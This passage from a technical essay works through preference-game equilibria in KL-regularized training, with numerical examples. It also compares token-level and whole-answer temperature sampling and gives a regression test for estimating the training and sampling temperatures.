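is the exact solution for a KL weight divided by w. This leaves the reference at its original strength and changes only what training added. With w = 2, the formula raises A's share in the two-answer game from 45 to 86 per cent, the same as retraining at half the τ. In the symmetric cycle, however, it gives A, B and C 35, 62 and 3 per cent, while retraining would give 45, 42 and 13. The reward in their proof is fixed, but win rates change when the policy does.

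### Sampling one token at a time

Language models normally apply the temperature T to each token, which gives a different result from applying it to whole answers. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the difference to normalization, because sampling by token rescales the probabilities after every token, by an amount that depends on the text so far, while sampling whole answers rescales them only once.

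Suppose the equilibrium gives A 45 per cent of the time, always in the same words, and B the rest of the time, in ten equally likely wordings, and that the first token shows which answer is coming. At T = 0.5, sampling by token gives A 40 per cent of the time, as in the table above. Sampling whole answers gives A 87 per cent of the time, because each wording of B has a probability of only 5.5 per cent, which squaring reduces by a much larger factor than it reduces A's 45 per cent. As T approaches zero, the probability of A approaches zero when sampling by token and one when sampling whole answers.

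*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives an exact formula for this gap. The gap depends on the Rényi entropy of the text that could follow each token, which measures how widely the probability is spread over possible continuations. In the example, the entropies are zero for A and log 10 for B, so at T = 0.5 the odds of A are ten times higher when we sample whole answers than when we sample token by token.

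Sampling by token does not always find the most likely answer either. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers. Rescaled to sum to one, their probabilities are 44 per cent for "ab" and 28 per cent each for "ba" and "bb". Although "ab" is the most likely answer, "b" is the more likely first token, so sampling by token at very low temperatures almost never gives "ab".

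Changing the sampling temperature also removes the protection against duplicate wordings. Splitting B into ten wordings leaves its total share of π* unchanged, but greatly reduces its share of the samples when we sample whole answers at T below 1. Sampling token by token has the same problem if the wordings of B begin with different tokens.

### Playing a game in a prompt and reaching an equilibrium in training

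Foster's models had to work out what to do from payoffs given in a prompt. Training on a preference game instead adjusts the probabilities of a model's answers, so the model is not shown the game and does not choose a strategy for it.

A model could reach the equilibrium of the preference game and still play matching pennies badly. Suppose training includes Foster's prompt, the reference model picks top and bottom equally often, and 95 per cent of raters prefer a reply that picks top because its prize is larger. At τ = 0.1, a model at the regularized equilibrium would pick top 98.9 per cent of the time, about as often as Foster's models did at k = 8. A model that picked top 50 per cent of the time, as correct play in matching pennies requires, would not have reached the equilibrium of the preference game.

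A model trained to π* can also vary its answers in the right proportions without being able to follow an instruction to choose J a third of the time. Games played in prompts therefore do not test whether training reached an equilibrium.

A direct test needs the reference probabilities and the raters' preferences, and it has to account for T. If users sample whole answers at T, then

log π_T(y) = c + (1/T) log μ(y) + P(y ≻ π*)/(τT)

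where c is the same for every answer to a prompt. At T = 1, the logarithm of π(y)/μ(y) rises in a straight line with the win rate, as in the earlier test. At any other T, answers with the same win rate can lie at different heights because their reference probabilities differ. Someone who ignored T could wrongly conclude that training had failed.

A reference that varies between answers also lets us estimate the two temperatures separately. With at least three suitable answers to a prompt, the coefficient on log μ(y) gives T, and the coefficient on the win rate then gives τ. With a uniform reference, log μ(y) is constant and we can estimate only the product τT. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had the same problem with λ. The method requires win rates against the model's answers at T = 1, so an outsider who can sample only at another temperature cannot apply it exactly.
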